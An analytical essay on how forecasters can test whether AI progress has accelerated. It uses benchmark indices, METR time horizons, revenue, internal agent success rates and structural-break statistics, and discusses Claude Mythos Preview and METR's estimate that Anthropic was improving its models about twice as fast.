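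A forecaster can check whether an apparent speedup comes from new questions entering the index by looking at tests that stayed the same across the suspected change, where scores are well away from 0% and 100%. Faster gains on such a test can't come from new questions, but they show faster progress only on that kind of question.

OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measure that doesn't depend on benchmark questions. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, so lower is better. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2. Someone who followed only perplexity would have concluded that progress had almost stopped between the first two models, while the ECI rose steeply.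 Perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the later training that produced reasoning models. It also depends on how a model splits text into pieces, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, which Zvi doubts but doesn't rule out.

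### Revenue and what staff believe

Revenue is Todd's favourite measure, because companies that pay for AI presumably get something useful from it and nobody can train a model to score well on it. By his count, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

Todd shows how steady growth could produce most of this apparent acceleration. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If two companies grow 3.5-fold and tenfold every year, and the faster one starts with 5% of the total, their combined revenue grows 3.8-fold in the first year, 4.3-fold in the second, 5.5-fold in the third and 7.1-fold in the fourth. The combined growth rate rises because the faster company makes up more of the total each year, even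 though neither company has accelerated. Todd's test was whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold once it made up most of the total, or slow to OpenAI's rate because it had no more market share to take.

Revenue also depends on prices, sales and the supply of computing power. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026, but Todd thought the company could not sustain this because there was not enough computing power to serve the customers. Revenue also doesn't reflect models that a company uses only internally, which are the ones most likely to speed up its research. Forecasters can use revenue to check whether benchmark gains are useful outside the test, but it is a poor way to tell when the rate of progress changed.

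Staff know about internal models, but their estimates of their own speed are unreliable. In a randomised trial described by The Indian Express, METR found that software developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. METR later estimated a real speed-up of about 20%. If developers had given the same answer both times, a survey would have shown no change while the true effect rose by almost 40 percentage points. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called informal staff polls at Anthropic very weak evidence.

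### Success on work inside the laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026, with an update under the same title on 18 November) reports how often AI agents succeed at tasks that OpenAI's own researchers give them. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge success, and groups tasks by how long they would probably take a person. It leaves out sessions with an unclear outcome and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

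The September report found that success rates generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths. But a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. METR counts only what a model completes alone when it measures horizons, so its standard is stricter than OpenAI's in this respect.

The Russian technology site iXBT gives the November figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building environments for training and testing models and 25% at writing code for the systems that run models.

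OpenAI warns that staff may have changed what they delegate, which could bias the trend either way. If tasks were split evenly between monitoring and code for running models, the average success rate would be 52% at the October rates. If monitoring grew to 70% of the tasks, the average would rise to 63% even though the agents had not improved at either. OpenAI's September report describes notable growth in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with high success rates. It also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the average and hide improvement.

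Spending on agents is an even less direct measure. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day in mid-August and about $2,400 a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Usage roughly quadrupled in two months, while success on two-to-four-hour tasks took seven months to double.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart of success on internal work when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. According to Naam, the chart covers only one period, so it shows the level of ability but not the rate of progress.

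Naam's 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google come from the two companies' data. When he estimates them from the models' ECI scores instead, he gets roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings ($2^5 = 32$). If each doubling takes four months, the agents would need another 20 months to reach the estimated nine-hour horizon on OpenAI's work.

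A rough calculation suggests that the slow growth since June, which leads Naam to argue that the gap is widening, depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The calculation places the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draws METR's curve through OpenAI's success rates for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
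| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On OpenAI's real work, the length of task that agents could complete with 50% success doubled almost as fast as it has on benchmarks, but the length they could complete with 80% success hardly grew. The agents improved a lot on long tasks but still failed a fair share of much shorter ones, so their success rate now falls more gradually as tasks get longer. The 80% figures are extrapolated from two much longer task lengths, which makes them less certain than the 50% figures. The slow growth at 80% matters to a forecaster whose milestone needs reliable work, but it doesn't show that progress on real work has stalled.

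The size of the gap is less certain than its growth. Naam has already raised OpenAI's success rates to account for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. Removing that fifth from the October figures above would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44. The extrapolated nine hours would still be 12 times as long, a gap of 3.6 doublings or about 14 months.

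The other reply to Naam is that the two kinds of task length are not comparable. METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, and someone who already knows the code may finish up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's lengths are times for an experienced insider, a 16-minute task there could take almost three hours on METR's scale. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to 3.3-fold, which is less than two doublings, or about seven months. Applying both corrections in full would remove almost all of the gap. However, the agents had human help, and without it their success would be lower and the gap wider.

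The gap could therefore be anything from negligible to more than 20 months, so a forecaster should not add 20 months to her date on Naam's figure alone. She may also have allowed for the gap already. Naam acknowledges that the AI 2027 forecasters expected benchmark tasks to be easier than real ones of the same length. If she requires a very long benchmark horizon for that reason, adding Naam's months would count the gap twice. Still, everyday experience makes some gap plausible. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out that most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people kept writing them after AI reached hour-long horizons on METR's tasks.

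### Choices to fix in advance

After picking a series, the forecaster still has to decide which models to include. She should write down both choices before she sees the next results. If she tries several combinations afterwards and keeps the one with the largest acceleration, she will find acceleration even in random noise.

She first has to decide whether to track all companies or one. In spring 2026, outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on trend on the ECI, while Anthropic's own index showed six months of progress in two. One of Todd's readers pointed out that both charts used the same Anthropic data, but the ECI chart compared Mythos with models from every company, and the other compared it only with earlier Anthropic models. Anthropic had been behind, so it could catch up quickly without the best available AI improving any faster. To forecast a milestone that any company could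 reach, she needs to track the best model from any company. Data from one company can still give an early warning if that company is already in the lead.

Results also differ between companies. iXBT reports that OpenAI's in-house version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The ratio is about 1.2, compared with the 1.9 METR found at Anthropic. At OpenAI's ratio, a three-year forecast shortens only to 30 months.

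She also has to decide whether to count unreleased models. Zvi notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate, but that the internal models do not. Including the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9. Unreleased models show progress earlier, but outsiders can't test them. METR could test Anthropic's, but Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

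Released and unreleased models need to be dated the same way. A company may finish training a model three months before releasing it. If the forecaster dates old models by their release and new ones by the end of training, the new ones will appear three months too early. At 14 ECI points a year, that puts them 3.5 points above the old trend line even if progress hasn't sped up. The simplest solution is to date every model by the end of its training, or to leave out the unreleased ones.

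The last choice is whether to count every release or only those that set a record. If every release counts, small, cheap models pull the average down, so a company that starts selling more of them appears to slow down. Record-setting models follow the frontier more closely, but their scores are more likely to be lucky. Suppose that all the leading models in a quarter are equally capable and that each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The best of two scores will be about 1.1 points too high on average, and the best of eight about 2.8 points too high. If companies go from two such releases a quarter to eight, the record rises by about 1.7 points, equal to about six weeks of progress at 14 points a year, even though the models haven't improved.

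## Testing whether the trend has changed

Once the forecaster has chosen a series and fixed her rules for which models count, she can test it for acceleration in four steps.

1. Fit one straight line to the whole series.
2. Fit a second version with a break, a date at which the slope (and perhaps the level) can change.
3. Compare how well the two versions predict models that neither fit included.
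4. Repeat the comparison with each model removed in turn.

Step 3 is necessary because the version with a break has more adjustable parameters, so it always fits the existing data at least as well as the single line. Step 4 guards against a result that depends on one release. For time horizons, she should take logarithms first, because steady doubling then becomes a straight line.

### How large a change the data can show

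Before she runs the test, she should work out what it could detect. An estimated slope has a typical error, called its standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the scatter (how far a model's score typically lies from the line), $t_i$ are the release dates and $\bar t$ is their average. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, the scatter is 2 points, and four new models come out at months 0, 2, 4 and 6. The average release date is month 3, so the releases are 3, 1, 1 and 3 months away from it. In years, the squares of those distances add up to 0.139, and the square root of that is 0.373. The standard error is therefore 2/0.373, or about 5.4 points a year.

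About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true slope. If the rate has risen from 15 to 22, an estimate from four models could plausibly fall anywhere from 11 to 33, and about one time in ten it would be below the old rate. A rise of that size is too small to detect reliably after six months. If the rate had risen to 30, the estimate would on average be 2.8 standard errors above the old rate, but the complications below make even that result only suggestive.

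| New releases | Standard error (points a year) | Rise from 15 to 22, in standard errors | Rise from 15 to 30 | Rise from 15 to 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 over six months | 5.4 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 7 over six months | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 7 over twelve months | 2.3 | 3.1 | 6.6 | 13.2 |

Three extra releases in the same six months reduce the error by only about a sixth. Spreading the seven releases over twelve months instead of six halves the error, because the slope can be estimated much more precisely from releases that are further apart. The last column shows a tripled rate, which would turn a three-year forecast into a one-year forecast. A change that large should stand out even with four releases, so if she sees nothing unusual after six months, she has good evidence that the rate hasn't tripled.

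The example is optimistic because it treats the 2-point scatter as known. If she estimates the scatter from the four new models, fitting the line leaves only two degrees of freedom. She then needs a difference of 4.3 standard errors, or 23 points a year, to reach the usual 5% level, and a rise from 15 to 30 points a year falls well short. With seven models she needs 2.6 standard errors, or about 6 points a year. The example also treats the old rate of 15 as exact, though it has its own error.

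It also assumes that the models' errors are independent, but one company's successive models often share strengths that raise their scores on a particular mix of benchmarks. If half of each model's error carries over to the next, the standard error for seven releases over a year rises from 2.3 to 2.8.

Finally, a series of only record-setters doesn't scatter evenly around its trend line. A model enters only if it beats every earlier one, so very low scores never appear, and one lucky score can keep the next few models out. This may be partly why real records lie closer to their trend than those in the example. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed the 13 reasoning models that had set ECI records since September 2024, and their scatter works out at about 1.2 points. With that figure, the standard error falls to 3.2 for four releases over six months and 1.4 for seven over twelve.

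### A worked test on the ECI

The economist Gregory Chow gave the standard test for a break at a known date in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (1960). The forecaster fits one line to all $n$ models and adds up the squared distances from it, which gives $R_1$. She then fits separate lines before and after the date and adds up the squared distances from both, which gives $R_2$. The test statistic is

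$$F = \frac{(R_1 - R_2)/2}{R_2/(n-4)}$$

The 2 is the number of extra parameters (a second level and a second slope), and the 4 is the number of parameters in the two lines together. A large $F$ means the break improves the fit more than two extra parameters usually would by chance.

The date to test should come from outside the series. METR's assessment of Anthropic measured growth since October 2025, so we can test whether the whole industry's ECI frontier has also risen faster since then. Of the 13 record-setters, six came out before October 2025 and seven between then and June 2026.

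A single line through all 13 rises by 14.2 points a year and gives $R_1 = 14.70$. The separate lines rise by 14.0 and 18.4 points a year and give $R_2 = 7.98$. So

$$F = \frac{(14.70 - 7.98)/2}{7.98/9} \approx 3.8$$

With 13 models, $F$ would exceed 3.8 about 6% of the time if the trend had not changed. The usual 5% threshold is 4.26, so the result just misses it.

The result depends on one model. GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, is the first model after the break and scored about 2 points below the overall trend. Without it, $F$ falls to 1.3, and chance alone would produce a larger value about a third of the time. A low score at the start of a period makes the fitted line steeper. It also explains why the new line in the original fit starts 1.7 points below the old one, a drop we wouldn't expect from faster progress.

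The broken line does better on new data. If the forecaster had fitted both versions in March 2026, just after GPT-5.4 Pro came out, the single line would have risen by 13.5 points a year and the newer part of the broken line by 18.7. The forecaster can test both against three later models. The first two are in Epoch AI's list, and the score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, comes from Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page.

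| Model | Predicted by one line | Predicted by the line with a break | Actual ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April) | 159.4 | 160.9 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | 161.1 | 163.3 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 164.3 | 167.7 | 166 |

The single line was too low all three times, with a typical error of 1.8 points. The broken line's typical error was 1.2 points, but for the last model it was too high by as much as the single line was too low. A modest acceleration would explain these results, but so would an unlucky score for GPT-5 Pro followed by a few good ones. Five of the seven newer models come from OpenAI, so they are weaker evidence than seven independent results.

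Even if the rise from 14.0 to 18.4 points a year is real, progress is only 1.3 times as fast, which shortens a three-year forecast to about 28 months. The 95% confidence interval for the newer slope runs from about 15 to 22 points a year, far below the 42 that a tripling would require. Through June 2026, progress in the best public models had not sped up nearly enough to turn three years into one. The factor of 1.9 at Anthropic comes from a different index that includes unreleased models.

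Anyone who repeats this test should take every score from the same edition of the ECI. According to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page, the index moved to a new statistical model in November 2026. Combining old scores for early AI models with new scores for recent ones could create a break in the trend where the two sets meet.

### When the break date comes from the data

Forecasters often choose which date to test for a break by looking at where the points on a chart turn upward. The ordinary Chow threshold is then too low, because the forecaster has in effect tried every date and kept the best. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

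Donald Andrews worked out the right threshold in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993). His method runs the test at every date in the middle of the sample, usually leaving out the first and last 15%, and keeps the largest result. The table compares the 5% thresholds for large samples, using his slightly corrected values from 2003. The thresholds apply to $F$ times the number of parameters that can change.

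| What can change at the break | Date fixed in advance | Date chosen from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Slope only | 3.84 | 8.68 |
| Slope and level | 5.99 | 11.72 |

When only the slope changes, the square root of the statistic is the difference between the two slopes, measured in standard errors. Choosing the date of the change after seeing the data raises the required difference from about 2 standard errors to about 3. In the example with four releases, the smallest convincing rise goes from 10.5 to almost 16 points a year, so a rise from 15 to 30 is no longer convincing, even if the scatter is known exactly. The ECI result for October 2025 gives $2 \times 3.8 = 7.6$, which is below the 8.5 needed for a fixed date with only 13 models and far below the 11.72 needed for a date chosen afterwards.

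Andrews's thresholds are only a guide for AI data, because they assume long series and don't strictly apply to lines fitted against time. A better method is to simulate a few thousand series with a steady upward trend and the same release dates and scatter as the real one. The forecaster then searches each series for a break, using the same full procedure she used on the real data. If fewer than 5% of them produce a break at least as strong as the real one, she can take the break seriously. She can also apply her record-setters rule to the simulated models, to correct for the uneven scatter that the rule creates.

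A search of this kind leaves out the ends of the series, so it cannot find a break in the last few months, which is often the period the forecaster cares about most. Chow's paper has a second test for this case. It fits a line to the older models only and checks whether the new ones fall further from it than ordinary scatter would explain. This test works even with one new model.

Epoch AI publishes a prediction interval against which a new record can be tested. It fitted its trend to models released up to 9 June 2026 and gave a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8 for a record set on 3 September, when OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 166, well inside the interval. But if the rate of progress had doubled on 9 June, the frontier would have reached only about 168.6 by 3 September, which is also inside, and it would have taken about five months to leave the interval. Astra's score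 is therefore consistent with steady progress but can't rule out a doubling that began in the summer.

Andrews offers a version of the test that doesn't assume any particular pattern of errors in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (2003). It measures how badly the last few points fit the old trend and compares that with every earlier run of the same length. The method needs a long history. With 13 record-setting models and the last three under test, there are only eight earlier runs of three. Even if the trend hadn't changed, the latest run would fit worst of the nine 11% of the time. Reaching the 5% level would take 21 earlier models, or about three years of records at the recent pace.

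### Epoch AI's search for acceleration

The most thorough public test is the April 2026 study in which Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures and compared them. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

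| Curve | Formula | What it means for the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | Can jump and change slope when reasoning models appear |
| Line with at most one break | Break date chosen from the data | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Rises more and more slowly |
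| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Keeps rising, faster for larger $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0-t)$ | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

The researchers compared the curves by testing how well they predicted later models. A very flexible curve can fit past data closely and still do badly on this test. For the ECI, they fitted all eight curves to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve missed the later ones. They then added the next model to the fit and repeated this until they ran out of data. They measured the errors at several distances into the future, but decided beforehand to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months.

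They also tried four versions of the data. One used only models that set a record on release, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two followed the best available score day by day, and one of these drew straight lines between records so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. Then they removed single models, or blocks covering a tenth of the daily data, and checked whether the ranking changed. They counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns.

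The main conclusions held in all four versions of the data. Progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, and the two separate lines predicted later models best across the three measures.

The WeirdML data showed no acceleration, since a single line fitted them best. On WeirdML, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change, and its result is weak evidence against a general acceleration.

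The study has other limits, most of which Epoch AI points out. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and companies can train models by trial and error. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check. The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes that arrived within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and more computing power for each answer. Dropping models from the data shows which curves fit nearly as well as the best one, but it is not a formal significance test.

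For a forecaster in late 2026, the date of the acceleration matters most. Epoch AI tested whether a single line fit the data for the whole period since 2023, and found that the trend had sped up in 2024. Someone who made a three-year forecast in early 2026 had probably already projected the faster trend, so the study gave them little reason to change their date.

### When the 2024 change happened

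In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted two lines to the scores of 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025, requiring the lines to meet at the date when the trend changed. The researchers tried 5,000 possible dates and chose 8 April 2024. The ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

Two standard scores that penalise extra parameters, the AIC and the BIC, favoured the break. Epoch AI converted the differences into evidence ratios for the break of 13.5 on the AIC and 5.7 on the BIC. The published AIC values also imply a test statistic of about 9.2, only a little above Andrews's critical value of 8.68. With 17 models, that makes the break likely but not certain. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the version with a break scored better about 90% of the time on the AIC and 80% on the BIC. The 90% intervals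 were 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. Epoch AI did not compare the break with a smooth exponential curve.

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after that interval ends. If that interval is right, the ECI sped up before reasoning models were released. But a fit whose lines must meet can put the date too early. If scores jumped and also began rising faster in September, such a fit has to start its faster line months earlier to reach the higher scores. Epoch AI drew separate lines through the September 2026 data, which rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The reasoning line is 4.7 points above the other on 12 September 2024. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February 2024.

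There are also signs of a real change before September. Among the non-reasoning models that set records in the same data, the ECI rose by only 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which came out in February 2024. From Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 a year later, a line through these models rises by about 11 points a year. The 6-point average therefore combines a flat year with a fast one, and the fast one began before any reasoning model came out. The weak point is GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval from 121 to 130. If its true value was near the bottom of that range, the first year wasn't flat.

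Since September 2024, frontier ECI scores have risen at a nearly steady 14 points a year. The ECI is therefore evidence for one large acceleration in 2024 and at most a modest one since.

### METR's doubling times by window

METR's time horizons appear to show a larger change. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three periods that all ended with the newest models.

| Models included | Doubling time | Doublings a year |
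|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 196 days | 1.9 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 |

Each later start gives a faster trend. Either a single break in 2024 or a steadily steepening curve would produce this pattern. The table can't be used to distinguish between them because all three periods include the newest models. The shortest period also has the fewest models, so its estimate is the least certain. METR's correction in March 2026 lowered the newest horizons and would make the 89 days slightly longer.

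Estimates of the speed-up differ widely. The rates in the first and last rows differ by a factor of 2.2. Ho and colleagues take METR's original paper to suggest a change from seven months to four in 2024, a factor of 1.75. Epoch AI found a speed-up of only 40%, which it dated to October 2024. These estimates use different models, task sets and starting dates, so a forecaster who quotes one should say which.

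The date matters because it limits the possible causes. If the trend changed in early 2024, reasoning models came too late to be the cause, though companies may already have been using more reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. A change in October would closely match the release of o1-preview. Part of the change may also come from the join between METR's short and long tasks. METR's data can't settle the question, because few models set records in 2024 and their estimated horizons have wide error ranges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, had an estimated horizon of 19 minutes in the data Epoch AI used, with an interval of 9 to 34 minutes. That interval spans almost two doublings, or about half a year of progress even at the fastest rate in the table.

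The choice of window can also determine how far a forecast moves. Suppose a forecaster reached three years by projecting a doubling time of 196 days. If she switches to 89 days, her forecast falls to about 16 months. If she had reached three years using 131 days, the same switch would shorten it only to about 24 months. If she had already been using 89 days, she would have no reason from the table to change her forecast.

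### How soon a new acceleration would show

Ho and colleagues simulated a future acceleration to test how quickly their method would detect it. Their standard simulation covers ten years of progress, with 600 models and 30 benchmarks. Capabilities rise at the historical rate of 0.55 units a year until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while the benchmarks keep getting harder at the old rate. They score each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discard scores close to 0% or 100%. The random variation in capability is 0.05 units, or about 1.2 points on the published ECI, which matches the scatter of the real record-setting models.

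The program receives only the scores. It estimates each model's capability, selects the most capable models, and fits two lines to them, with the break at the date that gives the best fit. If the second slope exceeds the first by more than a set factor, the program reports an acceleration.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Accelerations of four or eight times were hardly any quicker to detect than a doubling.

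The simulation's two to three months is far quicker than the slope-error example suggests. One reason is that the simulation has 60 models a year, while only about seven reasoning models a year have set records on the real ECI. At that rate, a forecaster would have about two new records after three months. Another possible reason is that the paper's formula, as printed, adds random variation before the break but not after it. If the simulation followed that formula, the new trend was unrealistically easy to see.

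The method also gives many false alarms. When the researchers simulated steady progress, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. It uses only the ratio of the two slopes, with no test of whether the difference could be due to chance. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times as likely when progress had sped up as when it hadn't ($1/0.38 \approx 2.6$). Ho and colleagues recommend using it to prompt further investigation, and suggest that methods designed for data that arrive over time would produce fewer false alarms.

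They also ran the method on real data. It placed a break in April 2024, when the rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That 1.95-fold increase was just below the twofold threshold they had set for an alarm, so the method would have missed the clearest acceleration on record. A lower threshold would have caught it but also raised more false alarms.

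## Finding the cause and judging whether it will last

How long a speedup in AI progress will last depends on its cause. Extra computing power can make one model unusually good without making later models improve any faster, while AI that speeds up AI research could keep making each new model arrive sooner. The two causes can look the same on a chart for the first few months.

A hypothetical index normally rises by 14 points a year. Half of the rise comes from a fourfold yearly increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) and half from better methods. A company that makes next year's fourfold increase today gains 7 points at once, equal to six months of normal progress. If its compute then grows at the usual rate, the index goes back to rising by 14 points a year, and a milestone that was three years away is now two and a half years away.

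Faster growth in compute alone could hardly turn a three-year forecast into a one-year forecast. Progress would have to triple to 42 points a year, of which better methods supply 7. To gain the other 35, compute would have to quadruple five times a year, which is about a thousandfold increase.

### What else to look for

Each possible cause should leave other traces besides the fast results.

| Cause | Effect on a three-year forecast | What else the forecaster should see |
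|---|---|---|
| Chance | Almost none | Later models fall back to the old line |
| One large step in training compute | Saves some months, once | Large models beat the trend, while smaller models from the same months stay on it |
| One company catching up | None, if any company could reach the milestone | The company slows down when it draws level, and the best model from any company stays on trend |
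| A new training method | Shortens it while the method still has room to grow | Gains are largest on the tasks that suit the method, and shrink as it takes up more of the compute |
| AI speeding up AI research | Can go on shortening it | Progress stays fast without faster growth in compute or staff |

Reinforcement learning, for example, could speed up progress for a year or two, until it uses too much compute to keep growing as quickly. When it uses 1% of a company's training compute, the company can make it ten times larger and raise total training compute by only 9%. When it uses half, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. *METR Time Horizons*, the post that estimated time horizons were growing tenfold a year, expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. It still took the fast growth as evidence for a median forecast of about three years to AGI.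 A forecaster who reached three years this way has already allowed for a slowdown, so she should move her date earlier if the slowdown doesn't come.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, forecasters had to judge whether a jump by a single model would last. Anthropic had fitted a line to the scores of its eight leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line. That gain would have taken about five months at the old rate, so if the jump was a one-off, it shortened a three-year forecast to about 31 months.

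Todd favoured chance and extra compute as explanations. If scores typically lie two points from the trend, as in the earlier example, chance alone would have to produce almost three times the usual error to explain the 5.8-point gap. But a trend line fitted to eight models has its own error, and people were discussing Mythos because its score was surprising. If chance accounts for two of the points, the other 3.8 equal a little over three months of progress.

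Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that Anthropic released soon after Mythos Preview, gives some support to the compute explanation. It was trained with the usual amount of compute and scored only about one point above the old trend line, which Anthropic considered within the normal range. This is the result to expect if Mythos owed its score mainly to its larger size. If Anthropic had found better methods that helped all its models, Opus 4.7 should have beaten the trend by more.

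Some people also took Opus 4.7 as a sign that Mythos had not sped up Anthropic's research. That inference is weaker, because a model takes months to develop and Mythos can't have been available for most of that time. Mythos's effect on research should appear mainly in models that Anthropic finished in the summer and autumn.

The size of the jump also depends on the date used for the model. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. If Mythos Preview was ready in February, two months before its April announcement, using that date puts it another 2.3 points above the line, assuming Anthropic's earlier models had no similar delay.

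By midsummer, the public evidence fitted a one-off jump fairly well. The 80% time horizon of Mythos Preview was below Todd's prediction. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's public model from June, scored 162.5 on the ECI, only 1.4 points above the single line fitted in March. The case for a lasting change depends mostly on models that Anthropic finished later and did not release.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

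METR gave outsiders their first independent account of those models on 5 November 2026. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free model access, which it used mostly for data analysis.

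The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and the answers Anthropic uses to grade them. It also had data on training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods. It held about 15 interviews with staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share.

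METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team's statistical estimate from the AECI was a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The team was less certain than that interval suggests, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

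The 95% interval covers only the scatter around one chosen model of the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and a forecaster should take this wider range seriously. At 1.1, a three-year wait falls to 33 months, and at 2.9 it falls to a little over 12. The choice of analysis can therefore determine whether the forecast stays close to three years or moves to about one.

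Three unreleased models strongly influence the estimate. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express. Because all three came from one company within a few months, they may share strengths on the AECI's benchmarks, so they're weaker evidence than three models from different companies. But they still count against a one-off jump at Mythos, as Zvi points out, because such a jump should have left them on a line parallel to the old trend line.

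According to Infobae, METR also gave two reasons why 1.9 might be too high. The AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, and models may have improved more on these than on other work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If it was a fifth below normal, the speed-up compared with a normal period is about 1.5.

#### What the assessment found about causes

METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. That removes the simplest one-off explanation for a whole year of faster progress, but compute could still have been growing at its usual rate and supplying its usual share of the gains. A company could also have moved more of its compute into reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster, so a new training method could still be a cause.

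METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, and it stressed how uncertain this was. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so on this guess AI alone was making progress 1.72 times as fast. If all the other causes faded and AI's contribution stayed the same, a three-year forecast would shorten to 21 months. If AI accounted for only half of the acceleration, it would shorten to 25 months.

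The team thought that causes other than AI played a large part in starting the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic took a similar view in its August risk report, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, while AI had been a key factor in keeping the faster trends going. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez gives hiring, a large new source of data and a research breakthrough as examples of causes that could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted so long.

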